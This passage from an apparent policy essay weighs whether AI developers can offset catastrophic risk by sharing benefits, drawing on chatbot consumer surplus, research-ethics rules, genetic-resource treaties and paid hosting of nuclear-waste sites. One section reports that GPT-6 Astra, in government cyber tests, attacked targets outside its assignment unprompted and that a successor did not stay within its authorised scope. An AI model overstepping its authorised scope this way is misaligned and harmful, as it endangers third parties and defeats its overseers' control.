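Users currently give up little in exchange for free or cheap access. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) cites a Fortune report that OpenAI was on course for $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026, or about $2 for each weekly user. The median American user values access at about $137 a year, which is far more than the ad revenue per user even if advertisers pay ten times as much to reach Americans. Users also provide information about themselves. OpenAI's agent, Dots, learns their preferences from their past conversations, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*. This makes the agent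 more useful to them, but it also gives them a reason to stay if the terms get worse.

The terms of access may well change. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that OpenAI has said it will always offer a plan without ads but has left open adding them to other paid plans. If OpenAI started charging free users $8 a month, someone who values access at $11.40 would keep only $3.40 of the benefit, and someone who values it at $5 would leave. Consumer surplus depends on the seller's current price, so a developer with few competitors could take back much of it without breaking any promise.

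Free access is mostly a good trade for the people who use it, and partly a gift. Even a pure gift would not necessarily settle what the developer owes, because people don't usually owe anything for benefits they never asked for.

### Could people have the tools without the danger?

Suppose the baker already makes good bread in an electric oven and now wants to add the wood-fired one. She can't defend the new oven by pointing out how much the residents enjoy her current bread, because they would have that bread anyway. Only the extra benefit from the new oven can help to justify the extra risk of fire.

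Similarly, an AI developer could keep offering its current models and stop building more dangerous ones. The $172 billion in consumer surplus came from tools people were already using in March 2026, so most of it does not count in favour of the next system. Altman and Pachocki list an automated AI researcher as a separate goal from the personal AGI, and expect that AI doing AI research will soon determine the pace of progress. Someone could consistently welcome today's chatbots and oppose building the automated researcher.

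The surplus data give only a rough idea of how much users gain as models improve. Between July 2025 and March 2026 the average value of a month's access rose by 27%, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues think better models partly explain this. From March to July 2026 the average fell slightly, and the total grew only because more people were using AI. This shows that the benefits can spread even when the average user isn't getting more out of the technology, though four months is too short to conclude that users have stopped caring about better models.

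The first of two good replies is that investors pay for free tools because they hope to profit from much more powerful ones, so the free tools might disappear if development stopped. OpenAI's revenue makes this uncertain. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, the company took in $20 billion in 2025, while its computing cost an estimated $9 billion or more. Even with its other costs, it might be able to keep existing models running on what customers and advertisers pay.

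The other reply is that future systems could bring benefits far beyond today's chatbots, such as cures for diseases. That may be right, but it is a different argument, because it justifies a risk people face now by gains that have not arrived. Free access to a chatbot does not give people any part of those gains.

### When wider access adds to the risk

Altman and Pachocki think that spreading AI widely makes the world safer. They argue that concentrated power is fragile, and that if many people have capable AI, more of the world can help build protections against AI's dangers. They compare these protections to the seatbelts, traffic laws and crash tests that made cars broadly beneficial. This is a serious argument, particularly for anyone who fears that a company or government could use AI to seize control. If they are right, free access also benefits people who never use it, because it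 makes them less likely to end up under somebody else's power.

But wide access also gives the tools to people who want to do harm. If only one user in ten million wanted to cause a disaster, 1.2 billion users would include 120 such people. That probably matters little if the system is a chatbot that drafts emails, but a great deal if it can break into power grids.

OpenAI acted on this concern in September 2026, when it named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities under its own safety framework and limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through software those targets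 relied on, without being asked to, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

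These restrictions seem sensible, and they are consistent with the "Right to AI", since Lehane excludes "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". But they are a problem for the view that people exposed to AI's risks will get their share of the benefits through access. If a system is more dangerous, its developer owes more to the people it endangers but can safely give them less access to it. Money doesn't have this problem, because a developer can pay people without giving them a dangerous tool.

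Some restrictions on access to AI products have more to do with price than safety. OpenAI launched its AI agent Dots on GPT-6 Astra in September for subscribers to more expensive plans. In December it extended Dots to the $20-a-month Plus plan, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026), but had not said whether users in Africa would get it. People on the free plan are exposed to the risks of the most capable systems but use a less capable one.

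Wide access can also speed up AI development. Subscriptions and advertising bring in money, and a billion users make a company more attractive to investors, who can then finance the next model. A free user in Lagos who looks at an ad therefore helps pay a very small part of the cost of the research that puts her at risk.

### The part of the claim that survives

Free and cheap AI products do share some of the benefits. People who use them gain something usually worth far more to them than what they give up, and they don't have to wait for a windfall. A developer who provides good free tools has a better case than one who sells only to large companies. The case would be stronger if the developer also paid to connect people who would never be profitable customers.

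However, even the typical American user's gain is modest compensation for a catastrophic risk. At $11.40 a month, she would receive about $10,000 by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts imply a risk of at least 1 in 500 if AI progress is slow and at least 1 in 100 if it is fast. For $10,000 to cover that risk, she would have to value her life at no more than about $5 million in the slow case and $1 million in the fast case. These figures don't subtract the benefits she could have had from safer tools. The girl in Azerbaijan faces the same risk and, if she never goes online, has no such gain to offset it.

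## What do research ethics and genetic-resource treaties let shared benefits justify?

Medical researchers expose people to risk to produce knowledge that mostly helps others, and international rules have governed this since the 1940s. Governments later negotiated rules for companies that profit from another country's plants, microbes and viruses. Both sets of rules include benefit-sharing, and both have been used long enough to show what institutions let it justify.

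### The tests a trial must pass

Three texts matter most here. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024), first adopted in 1964, is the medical profession's own statement of principles. The more detailed *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-Related Research Involving Humans*, published by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) and last revised in 2016, pay particular attention to research in poor communities. In the United States, many federal agencies share a regulation called the Common Rule. Its section in the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Criteria for IRB approval of research* lists what a research ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB), must find before it approves a study.

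If a company wants to test a malaria drug in a rural district, a research ethics committee reviews the risks before the company recruits anyone. The committee has to find that the researchers have minimised the risks and that those remaining are reasonable given what the participants might gain and what the study might teach. Some risks are too high whatever the benefit. The CIOMS guidelines give the example of deliberately infecting healthy people with anthrax or Ebola, which would be unacceptable even if the volunteers agreed and the study led to an effective vaccine.

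American research ethics boards may count only the benefits of the research itself, not those of treatment people would have received anyway. Likewise, the baker with the wood-fired oven could not count the bread she already sold.

Next, the company needs each person's consent. It has to explain the aims, the risks and who is paying for the study, and people may refuse or leave at any time without penalty. Under the Declaration, researchers remain responsible for participants' safety "even though they have given consent", so consent can't justify a study that is too dangerous. Researchers normally still need consent when the risk is low.

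The company must also choose its participants fairly, for scientific reasons and not because they are poor and easy to recruit. Under the Declaration, research on people in especially vulnerable situations is justified only if it also responds to their health needs and they stand to benefit from the results. This benefit is necessary but not sufficient, because the study must still pass every other test.

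Before the trial starts, the company must also plan how to share the results, but this does not let it skip anything earlier on the list.

#### People who cannot consent

Researchers sometimes need to study patients who are unconscious or have severe dementia. The Declaration allows this if a legal representative agrees and the research is either likely to benefit the patient personally or involves only minimal risk and burden. Under the CIOMS guidelines, a committee may permit slightly more than minimal risk when the research is very valuable and there is no other way to do it.

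Consent is harder to get in emergency medicine, because a stroke patient may arrive with no relative to ask. CIOMS asks researchers to publicise their plans in the community beforehand, and bars the study if it lacks "substantial support" there. Researchers who can't get consent therefore face tighter limits on risk and need somebody else's agreement, and they can't make up for the missing consent by paying more.

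### Does payment count against the risk?

The US drug regulator's guidance, the FDA's *Payment and Reimbursement to Research Subjects* (2018), advises committees to treat payment as a recruitment incentive and says they should not weigh it as a benefit. The Declaration doesn't directly address whether payment counts as a benefit, but it lists incentives and anticipated benefits separately among the things researchers must tell participants.

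CIOMS goes further and objects to paying people for risk. It says researchers should pay participants for their time and inconvenience, using the local minimum wage as a guide. If two trials each take 40 hours and the minimum wage is €10 an hour, participants in each should get about €400, even if one trial is a thousand times more likely to kill them. Under the Risk Compensation Principle that Bostrom and colleagues propose for policymakers, people in the more dangerous trial would be owed far more.

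It makes sense to keep payment out of the committee's judgement. A committee should reject a study that has a 1 in 100 chance of killing each participant and would answer a trivial question. If payment counted as a benefit, the sponsor could offer each participant another $100,000 and apply again. The study would be just as dangerous and pointless, but it might pass. It would also be cheapest to run such studies among poor people, who would accept less.

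The American position became less clear in 2013. Until then, guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had said that payment should never be viewed as a way of offsetting risks. The department deleted that sentence and accepted that payment may include compensation for risk and that money may be a legitimate motive for taking part. The Petrie-Flom Center's *OHRP Revises Guidance on Remuneration for Human Research Subjects* (2013) called this "a real paradigm shift". The advocacy group Public Citizen objected that the change weakened protection and made exploitation more likely.

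One decent argument for the change is that miners and deep-sea divers earn more because their work is dangerous, so it seems odd to forbid the same arrangement for people who test drugs. HHS noted that many people would not join a risky study without payment. But a diver's employer has to follow the safety rules however well it pays, and a committee can let participants earn extra for a risk without letting the payment decide whether the risk is acceptable. Under the Common Rule, the committee still weighs the risks against the benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce.

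The rules treat other benefits differently:

| Benefit | Who receives it | How a committee treats it |
|---|---|---|
| The medical effect of the trial drug | Participants | Weighs it against the risk |
| Knowledge that improves care | Future patients | Weighs it against the risk |
| Payment for taking part | Participants | Leaves it out, under the FDA's guidance |
| Continued access to the drug after the trial | Participants | Requires it separately |
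| Clinics, training or a share of profits | The host community | May require it separately, for fairness |

Sharing can still affect the committee's judgement indirectly. As CIOMS points out, a community won't benefit from a successful drug unless people there can get it at a reasonable price. A plan to supply the drug therefore makes the research more valuable, which can help justify a moderate risk. The plan is then a contributing condition in the sense used earlier. Handing out cash wouldn't have this effect, because it doesn't make the research more useful.

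If AI developers followed the same approach, they could count the diseases their systems might cure towards justifying the risk, provided the cures depended on the risky systems, but they could not count a dividend. CIOMS objects to paying people for risk mainly because of undue inducement, where a large offer persuades people to volunteer against their better judgement. That objection is less relevant to AI developers. Nobody has asked the girl in Azerbaijan to volunteer, so a payment can't distort her decision to take part. Compensating her for the risk would be fine, but it would not make the risk acceptable.

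### What participants are owed afterwards

Suppose the malaria drug works and the trial ends. A participant who still needs the drug could lose access to it, even though she took a risk to help show that it was safe. Post-trial access is meant to prevent this. The Declaration requires sponsors and researchers to arrange, before the trial, for participants to get a beneficial and reasonably safe treatment afterward if they still need it. The sponsor, the health system or the government may provide it. An ethics committee must approve any exception, and researchers must describe the arrangements when they ask for consent.

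CIOMS bases this duty partly on beneficence and partly on reciprocity, because participants helped produce valuable data and researchers should help them in return. The duty is stronger if stopping the drug would leave someone seriously disabled, or if no alternative exists locally. It can end when the public health system starts to supply the drug, or after a period agreed in advance. CIOMS also concedes that sponsors may be unable to meet the duty fully for very large numbers of people, which would be a problem for a promise to the whole world.

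Reciprocity is closer to the argument from contribution than to the argument from exposure. A participant in the placebo group may have faced little danger, but she still helped produce the result. Someone in the next village who faced a risk from the trial without taking part would have a different complaint, and post-trial access would not address it.

Under a separate duty in the CIOMS guidelines, sponsors must give injured participants free treatment and compensation, even if nobody was at fault. Sponsors can't ask people to waive these rights, and they have to arrange insurance before the trial begins. If a participant dies, the payment goes to their dependants, but after human extinction there would be no dependants to pay.

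### Reasonable availability or fair benefits?

Post-trial access covers trial participants, but others in their community may also have a claim. In the 1990s, critics accused Western sponsors of testing drugs in poor countries that could never afford to buy them. One response, adopted in earlier CIOMS guidelines, was a rule of *reasonable availability*, under which sponsors must ensure that a successful product reaches the population that hosted the research.

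A group of African and Western researchers and ethicists who met in Malawi in 2001 rejected this test and proposed *fair benefits* instead, in *Moral Standards for Research in Developing Countries* (2004). They argued that reasonable availability guarantees one kind of benefit, when what matters is whether the community gets enough. An early trial may produce no product, and most drugs fail. A community might also prefer a clinic, clean water or trained nurses to a drug for a disease that few people there have. On their view, any package is fair if it is large enough for the burdens involved and the community freely accepts it. They also wanted a public record of past agreements, so that a community could see what others had received.

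One of their cases was a trial of a hepatitis A vaccine among about 40,000 children in Thailand. The vaccine was too expensive for the Thai government to give to everyone afterwards, so it would have been hard for the trial to meet a strict rule of reasonable availability. But the children in the trial received vaccines against both hepatitis A and hepatitis B, and the trial improved local health services. The district seems unlikely to have been better off without it.

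Alex London and Kevin Zollman objected in *Research at the Auction Block* (2010) that communities would bid each other down. Suppose ten districts could host a trial equally well, and hosting would cost each of them $200,000 in staff time and disruption. The sponsor expects to make $10 million. One district asks for a clinic worth $3 million, another offers to host for $2 million, and a third offers to host for $1 million. The bidding can continue until the winner receives only slightly more than $200,000 and the sponsor keeps nearly all the gain. Every district has acted sensibly and the winner has agreed freely, but the result is almost the opposite of what the fair benefits approach was supposed to achieve.

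A public record of past agreements might help, but it would also show sponsors the least that any district had accepted. The districts could do better by agreeing on a minimum or letting a national government negotiate for all of them. Reasonable availability sets part of the benefit in advance, so a desperate district can't bargain it away, but a sponsor can still satisfy it with a product that is worth little to the district. Much of this dispute stems from philosophers' disagreement about whether a deal that leaves everyone better off can still be exploitative.

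The 2016 CIOMS guidelines combine the two approaches. In poor communities, research must respond to local health needs, and sponsors must make every effort to supply any successful product. Sponsors should also provide additional benefits, such as investment in local clinics, where these are needed to make the overall distribution fair. Investing in a clinic therefore doesn't excuse a sponsor from trying to supply the drug. This combination seems better than either rule alone, although "every effort" gives sponsors a lot of discretion.

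#### A percentage of profits

In 2000, the ethics committee of the Human Genome Organisation, an international association of geneticists, recommended that companies profiting from genetic research give part of their annual net profit to healthcare infrastructure or humanitarian work. Its *Statement on Benefit-Sharing* gave 1% to 3% as an example. The money could also help people who had not taken part in the research. The committee reasoned that all humanity shares the genome and should share in the benefits of studying it.

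The geneticists' formula resembles the Windfall Clause, but it applies to much smaller profits. A company with annual profits of $100 billion would give $1 billion to $3 billion under the formula and nothing under the clause's illustrative brackets, assuming a $120 trillion world economy. With profits of $2.4 trillion, it would give $24 billion to $72 billion under the formula and about $251 billion under the clause. Neither amount depends on how much danger the company creates. The geneticists had no reason to include it, since the risks of donating a blood sample are small and ethics committees were already reviewing them.

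### Paying for plants and knowledge

Treaties on genetic resources address a different problem. For centuries, collectors took useful plants from poorer countries, and companies abroad kept the profits. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognised that countries have authority over their own genetic resources. The 2010 Nagoya Protocol, a supplementary treaty, sets out how access and benefit-sharing should work.

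Suppose a French cosmetics company wants to study a resin from a tree in Madagascar:

1. The company asks the national authority for permission. This is *prior informed consent*, and the authority may refuse. If the company wants to use traditional knowledge held by an indigenous community, that community must approve or be involved as well.
2. The two sides negotiate a contract, known as *mutually agreed terms*. It might include a fee, royalties, joint research or training for local scientists.
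3. The national authority issues a permit that serves as proof of both steps.
4. France has to take measures to ensure that companies working there obtained their materials legally.

The company needs both the permission and the contract. Offering generous royalties doesn't entitle it to take the resin after Madagascar has refused. A country can, however, choose not to require consent for its own resources. The treaty also has weaknesses, including that the United States isn't a party, having never ratified the underlying convention.

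#### What the San received for Hoodia

The San peoples of southern Africa have long chewed *Hoodia*, a succulent plant, to hold off hunger and thirst on hunting trips. In the mid-1990s, South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR) applied for a patent on the plant's appetite-suppressing compounds without consulting the San. It licensed the patent to a British company, Phytopharm, which brought in the drug company Pfizer. A slimming product looked as if it could be very profitable.

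After a campaign by the San's lawyers and supporters, the CSIR and the South African San Council signed an agreement in 2003, seven years before the Nagoya Protocol. The San would receive 8% of the payments the CSIR received for reaching milestones in developing the product, and 6% of the CSIR's royalties. Because these were percentages of what the CSIR received, not of sales, a product with $100 million in sales and a 5% royalty to the CSIR would bring the San $300,000, or 0.3% of sales.

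No such product reached the market. Pfizer withdrew in 2003, and its successor, Unilever, stopped in 2008 over doubts about safety and effectiveness. The San received no royalties, and their milestone payments totaled roughly half a million rand (under $100,000), or less than $1 for each of the about 100,000 San.

The agreement was still an achievement, because it publicly recognised the San as holders of the knowledge and became an important precedent. But it came years after the patent application, when the San could no longer decide whether anyone should commercialise what they knew. It also shows that a percentage can be worth little when it applies to a narrow stream of income from an uncertain product. When the product failed, the San lost only their royalties, but people exposed to AI could also lose their lives.

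### Virus samples and vaccines

Viruses are closer to the AI case because they are dangerous. For decades, countries freely sent influenza samples to laboratories coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO), and vaccine manufacturers used the samples to prepare for a pandemic. Indonesia had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. It stopped sending most of its samples around the start of 2007, after learning that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Its government expected that Indonesians couldn't afford or obtain such a vaccine in a pandemic.

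This was a risky way to protest, because the laboratories needed new samples to track the virus for everyone, including Indonesians. But it worked, and in 2011 WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which treats sharing viruses and sharing benefits as equally important.

A vaccine manufacturer that wants samples from WHO's network must sign a contract and choose at least two commitments from a list. It can, for instance, donate 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it produces it, or reserve 10% for WHO at an affordable price. Companies that use the network also pay a combined $28 million a year towards preparedness. Countries would receive the vaccines only in a pandemic, but they get some benefit from the annual payments even if there never is one.

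Indonesia succeeded because it had something the manufacturers needed, which the girl's village does not have. The benefits also secured cooperation that made everyone safer, whereas a dividend from an AI company wouldn't in itself reduce anyone's risk.

#### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

After COVID-19, governments tried to extend this bargain to other diseases through the Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments, and donate at least half of that. But governments left the detailed rules to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, as a WHO statement in Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains.

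WHO member states missed their original deadline of May 2026 for agreeing on pathogen access and benefit sharing. One major dispute concerns genetic sequences, which let a company start designing a vaccine without a physical sample. Richer countries want users to be able to download sequences anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Poorer countries would then share their data without knowing who had used it, and they could hardly claim a share of the benefits from a company they couldn't identify.

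The September talks brought the two sides closer but produced no consensus. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that negotiators were still discussing how to define a pathogen with pandemic potential and whether to exclude influenza, which already has its own framework. After another two weeks of meetings in November, governments were aiming to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

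The governments in these talks have spent years negotiating who must sign a contract and what it must contain, even though nearly all of them accept that sharing is fair in principle and the recent pandemic killed millions of people. Agreeing on how to share AI's benefits would probably be at least as hard, because the sums could be much larger and a few companies in two countries hold most of the technology.

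### How far the comparison with AI goes

The treaties set terms for the use of a resource. A company that pays Indonesia for a virus sample has bought the right to study it, but not to infect Indonesians. If it ran a careless laboratory and the virus escaped, it couldn't defend itself by pointing to its vaccine donations. As far as these treaties are concerned, AI developers who share their profits are in the same position. The payment may settle what they owe for the things they used, but they need separate permission to endanger people.

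Developers could reply that AI also depends on a common resource, as in Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's argument from contribution. One provision of the Nagoya Protocol fits this reply. It directs governments to consider a global fund for cases where nobody can obtain prior consent. In 2024 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed to create a similar fund for genetic sequences, and asked larger companies that use them to contribute around 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue. This is a good precedent for collecting money from AI developers on behalf of everyone, including the girl in Azerbaijan, but it would not justify exposing them to danger.

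Research ethics deals with danger more directly, and developers have a better reply to it. A researcher chooses participants, excludes anyone too frail and lets people leave, but nobody can screen eight billion people or excuse those who object. If each person had to consent, a single refusal would stop the project, and the same rule would have prevented cars and power stations. The US Common Rule also tells review boards to ignore the long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, such as its effects on public policy, so a board could approve a study without considering whether its results would eventually endanger the world.

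This reply shows that the rules for trials can't simply be copied, but it doesn't show that sharing should replace them. The Common Rule leaves long-range effects out of one committee's job, but that doesn't make those effects acceptable. Medical research also already has an approach to people who can't consent. Applied to AI, it would require either that the risk be minimal or that the people exposed stand to benefit personally by enough to outweigh it.

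Whether AI's risk is minimal depends heavily on the estimate. CIOMS describes minimal risk by comparison with the risks an average healthy person faces in daily life. Under the slow-progress forecast, the girl's risk is 1 in 500 by 2100, or about 1 in 37,000 a year if spread evenly. Under the fast-progress forecast, it is about 1 in 7,400 a year, close to the worldwide risk of dying on the roads, roughly 1 in 7,000. Both AI estimates are lower bounds because they assume that the catastrophe kills only a tenth of humanity. If it killed everyone, her yearly risk would be about 1 in 3,700 under the slow forecast and 1 in 740 under the fast one.

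Comparing AI with ordinary traffic gives little support for accepting AI's risks, even on the lowest figures, where AI arguably adds no more to a person's danger than traffic does. CIOMS warns against using risks that are themselves unacceptable as a benchmark, and many road deaths are avoidable. The comparison also covers only the risk to each individual. Road accidents never kill everyone in the same year, and no ethics committee has needed a rule for a study that might kill everyone.

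The other route is personal benefit, which gives AI developers their best chance of justifying the risk under research ethics. If advanced AI would cure diseases the girl is likely to get, and this benefit outweighed the risk to her, developers could compare her to an unconscious patient who receives a promising experimental drug. But the drug must also be at least as good for the patient as any established treatment. For AI, the obvious alternatives are to keep using existing systems or to develop new ones more slowly and carefully. A developer would have to show that fast, dangerous development leaves the girl better off than either alternative.

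Even then, the doctor can't decide alone. Either a representative has to speak for the patient or the community has to support the research. An independent committee must also approve the research and can stop it later. No comparable body approves the risk to the world's population before a developer trains a new model. The developer decides whether the risk of its own project is acceptable, and it would also decide how much of the proceeds to share.

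## What happened when communities were paid to host hazardous facilities?

Few people want radioactive waste stored near their homes. After years of protest against sites chosen without local consent, several countries began asking towns to volunteer and paying the ones that agreed. These towns could usually refuse, unlike the people exposed to AI's risks.

A *host community agreement* is a contract between the developer of a hazardous facility and the place where it will stand. Details vary, but a careful process has five parts:

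1. The developer invites communities to come forward before it has settled on a site.
2. A community that comes forward can withdraw at any point until it signs a final agreement.
3. Independent experts check the developer's safety case. The community gets money to hire its own advisers, and a national regulator must license the facility whatever the community decides.
4. The developer pays in stages, with small sums to cover the cost of taking part, more at signing, and the rest over decades as it builds and runs the facility.
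5. The residents or their elected council vote.

The regulator does much the same job as a research ethics committee, because a town can agree to host a facility but can't sell the developer an exemption from the safety rules.

### The Wolfenschiessen survey

The best-known evidence on such payments comes from Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village of about 2,000 people in the canton of Nidwalden. Switzerland's nuclear waste cooperative, Nagra, wanted to bury low- and intermediate-level waste under a nearby mountain, the Wellenberg. The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed people in the area in spring 1993. *Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2000) summarises what they found.

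Interviewers first asked whether people would permit a repository in their own community, and 50.8% said yes, 44.9% said no and 4.3% did not care. The interviewers then repeated the question, adding that the Swiss parliament had decided to compensate every resident of the host community. They offered 117 people CHF 2,500 a year each, 102 people CHF 5,000 and 86 people CHF 7,500. Support fell to 24.6% of the 305 respondents.

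The offers were generous. The median household in the survey earned CHF 5,250 a month, so a couple offered the top amount would have gained nearly three months' household income every year. But the size of the offer had no significant effect on people's answers.

#### Why the offer backfired

Economists normally expect a payment to persuade some people and deter nobody. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee explained their result by *crowding out*, in which payment weakens a motive people already had. A resident might accept the repository as a civic duty, since the waste already exists and somebody has to take it. Once parliament offers her money, the request looks more like a sale, and she may no longer feel obliged to agree.

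Frey and Jegen put this in a simple model. A person chooses how much to cooperate, P, by weighing the benefits B against the costs C, and both depend on an outside incentive, E. The effect of a larger incentive on the level she chooses, P*, is:

dP*/dE = (B_PE − C_PE) / (C_PP − B_PP)

The bottom of the fraction is positive because each extra bit of cooperation brings less benefit and costs more than the last, so the sign depends on the top. C_PE is negative if the incentive makes extra cooperation less costly, as a price ordinarily does. B_PE is negative if the incentive reduces the satisfaction of cooperating. If this loss is larger than the price effect, paying people makes them cooperate less.

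Support did not measurably recover as the offers rose, although it should have if the only effect of payment, besides the money itself, was to destroy people's sense of duty. Suppose a resident would accept a burden of CHF 3,000 a year out of duty alone. If an offer of CHF 2,500 destroys her sense of duty, she is CHF 500 short and refuses, but she should accept an offer of CHF 5,000. The survey could have missed a difference of ten percentage points, because only about 100 people heard each amount. Alternatively, some people may have regarded any payment as a bribe, in which case a bigger one would not help.

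Another explanation is that people took the payment as a sign of danger. They may have reasoned that parliament would not pay every resident thousands of francs a year to live near something harmless. This could also explain why the amount made so little difference, because a larger offer is more attractive but also more alarming. But when Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked respondents directly, few said they saw a link between the size of the payment and the risk. People are not always good at reporting why they changed their minds, though, so this explanation could still be right.

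When the interviewers raised the offer for respondents who had refused, almost nobody switched. This suggests that few of them had been bargaining for more money, although they had nothing to lose by refusing a hypothetical offer.

Later studies had mixed results. *Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines?* describes a large randomised experiment in Germany in which each person made one yes-or-no choice. Offering money to the community did not change support for a new line, and offering it to individuals reduced support. The payments may have crowded out people's sense of civic duty, or made the line seem more dangerous. In Pennsylvania, a developer offered jobs, cash and guaranteed house prices to any township that would take radioactive waste, and none volunteered. Frey and Jegen report that when researchers asked 509 township supervisors about tripling the cash,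 the larger offer reduced the supervisors' own willingness to accept the waste by 11 percentage points, after allowing for the extra public support they expected it to bring.

By contrast, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2024), in *Nuclear Waste in My Backyard*, tested a local referendum combined with payments in a randomised choice experiment and concluded that the combination could overcome opposition to a repository. In their working paper, they also found that people supported nuclear power less when it might bring a repository nearby. If some opponents want the electricity without the waste, they may have little sense of duty for payments to weaken.

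### What the Swiss voters did

In May 1994 Nagra, the village and the canton signed a real agreement. Wolfenschiessen would get CHF 3.5 million a year for forty years, and the canton's power company would get free electricity worth about the same, according to Berclaz, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*. The village's share was about CHF 1,750 per resident each year, less than the lowest offer in the survey.

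The villagers accepted the offer, with 63% voting to host the company that would build and run the repository and 70% approving the zoning, according to *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg*. So the village that became famous for turning against a paid repository voted for one about a year later. The vote doesn't refute crowding out, because nobody knows how many villagers would have said yes without payment. But the money went to the village as a whole, on terms its own representatives had negotiated, so it may have felt less like a bribe than a personal cheque from parliament would have.

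The project also needed the canton's permission, and in June 1995, 52.5% of Nidwalden's voters refused it. Opponents argued that politics had counted for more than geology in the choice of site. The neighbouring resort of Engelberg, which lies in another canton, feared for its tourism and had asked for its own compensation. The free electricity was worth only about CHF 100 a year for each person in Nidwalden, so most of the canton's voters would have lived near the repository for a small fraction of what Wolfenschiessen got.

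In 2002 the company asked only for an exploratory tunnel to study the rock. This time 57.5% of the canton voted no. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Wolfenschiessen, which stood to gain financially, was again in favour. The company then gave up on the site.

Swissinfo quoted Nagra's president as hoping that parliament would take the veto away from the cantons, and as objecting to 28,000 voters deciding the fate of the whole country's nuclear waste. Parliament later removed the veto. When Nidwalden voted again in 2011, nearly 80% rejected a repository, but the result was no longer binding, as World Nuclear News' *Local voters in favour of new Swiss plant* explains.

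### Gyeongju

South Korea's government spent about twenty years trying to choose a site for its nuclear waste, but local protest defeated every attempt, the last in Buan county in 2003 and 2004. The government then sought a site for only the less dangerous waste and banned any facility for spent reactor fuel there. It offered the host community 300 billion won (about $300 million), fees for each shipment, a particle accelerator and the headquarters of the state nuclear company. FNCA, an Asian forum for nuclear cooperation, reported that the 300 billion won would arrive early in construction.

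Four local governments applied. Each held a vote on 2 November 2005, and the one with the highest share in favour would win, provided that at least a third of its voters took part. Nuke Info Tokyo's *South Korean nuclear waste dump vote* gives the results:

| Place | Turnout | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Gyeongju | 70.8% | 89.5% |
| Gunsan | 70.2% | 84.4% |
| Yeongdeok | 80.2% | 79.3% |
| Pohang | 47.7% | 67.5% |

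The Korean government fixed the payment in advance, so the towns couldn't bid each other down as London and Zollman feared that hosts of drug trials would. They competed on local support instead, which gave officials a strong reason to produce as many yes votes as they could. In her Nuke Info Tokyo article, Masako Sawai describes officials applying for absentee ballots on other people's behalf and telling elderly voters how to vote. Her account is partisan, since she campaigned against the site in all four places. Cheating alone probably couldn't have produced a majority of 89.5%, but much less cheating could have decided whether Gyeongju beat Gunsan.

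Oneindia's *Historic Korean city wants future with nuclear dump* (2007) described the nuclear waste project as still popular in Gyeongju. The facility later opened, and in March 2026 regulators approved a second stage that brought its capacity to 225,000 drums, according to The Asia Business Daily. In the same newspaper's *Gyeongju City Council Issues Statement*, the council demands the 8.5 billion won a year in support fees that it says the government promised. It also objects that a new law offers nothing for the spent fuel already stored at the city's nuclear plant.

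Yeongdeok, which lost in 2005, has since won a competition to host two large nuclear reactors after citing a poll in which 86% of residents approved, according to SBS Star's *Two New Large-Scale Nuclear Reactors to be Built in Yeongdeok*.

### Ignace and Wabigoon Lake

Canada spent much longer on a harder problem, the permanent burial of spent nuclear fuel. In 2010 its Nuclear Waste Management Organization invited communities to express interest in hosting the site. Twenty-two did, and over the next decade the organisation narrowed them down on geological and social grounds.

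One finalist was Ignace, a town of about 1,200 people in north-western Ontario. Its agreement is worth about C$170 million over some eighty years, or around C$1,800 per resident each year. In April 2024, 77% of participants in a community vote favoured hosting the repository, and the council agreed to host it that July.

The site is on the traditional territory of Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, and the organisation had said it would not proceed without the Nation's agreement too. The Nation voted yes in November 2024, on financial terms that it did not make public, and the organisation chose the site ten days later. The Nation stressed that it had agreed to detailed study of the site and had not yet approved the repository. It will run its own assessment alongside the federal regulator's. A second First Nation, Eagle Lake, which is in much the same position as Engelberg was, then went to court,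 saying that the site is also on its territory and that the organisation had wrongly left it out.

### Östhammar and Oskarshamn

Sweden's nuclear waste company, SKB, first looked for a site in the north. Residents of Storuman voted against hosting the facility in 1995, as did residents of Malå in 1997, and SKB left both places. It then focused on municipalities that already had nuclear plants, where many people worked in the industry or knew someone who did. By 2009 the choice was between Östhammar and Oskarshamn.

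Before SKB chose a site, it and the plant owners agreed to support development in the two municipalities with up to 2 billion kronor. The losing municipality would get 75% of the value and the winner 25%, because the winner would also get the construction work and the permanent jobs. Under this split, neither council could increase its share of the development money by exaggerating its site's merits, and people in the losing municipality had less reason to resent the result.

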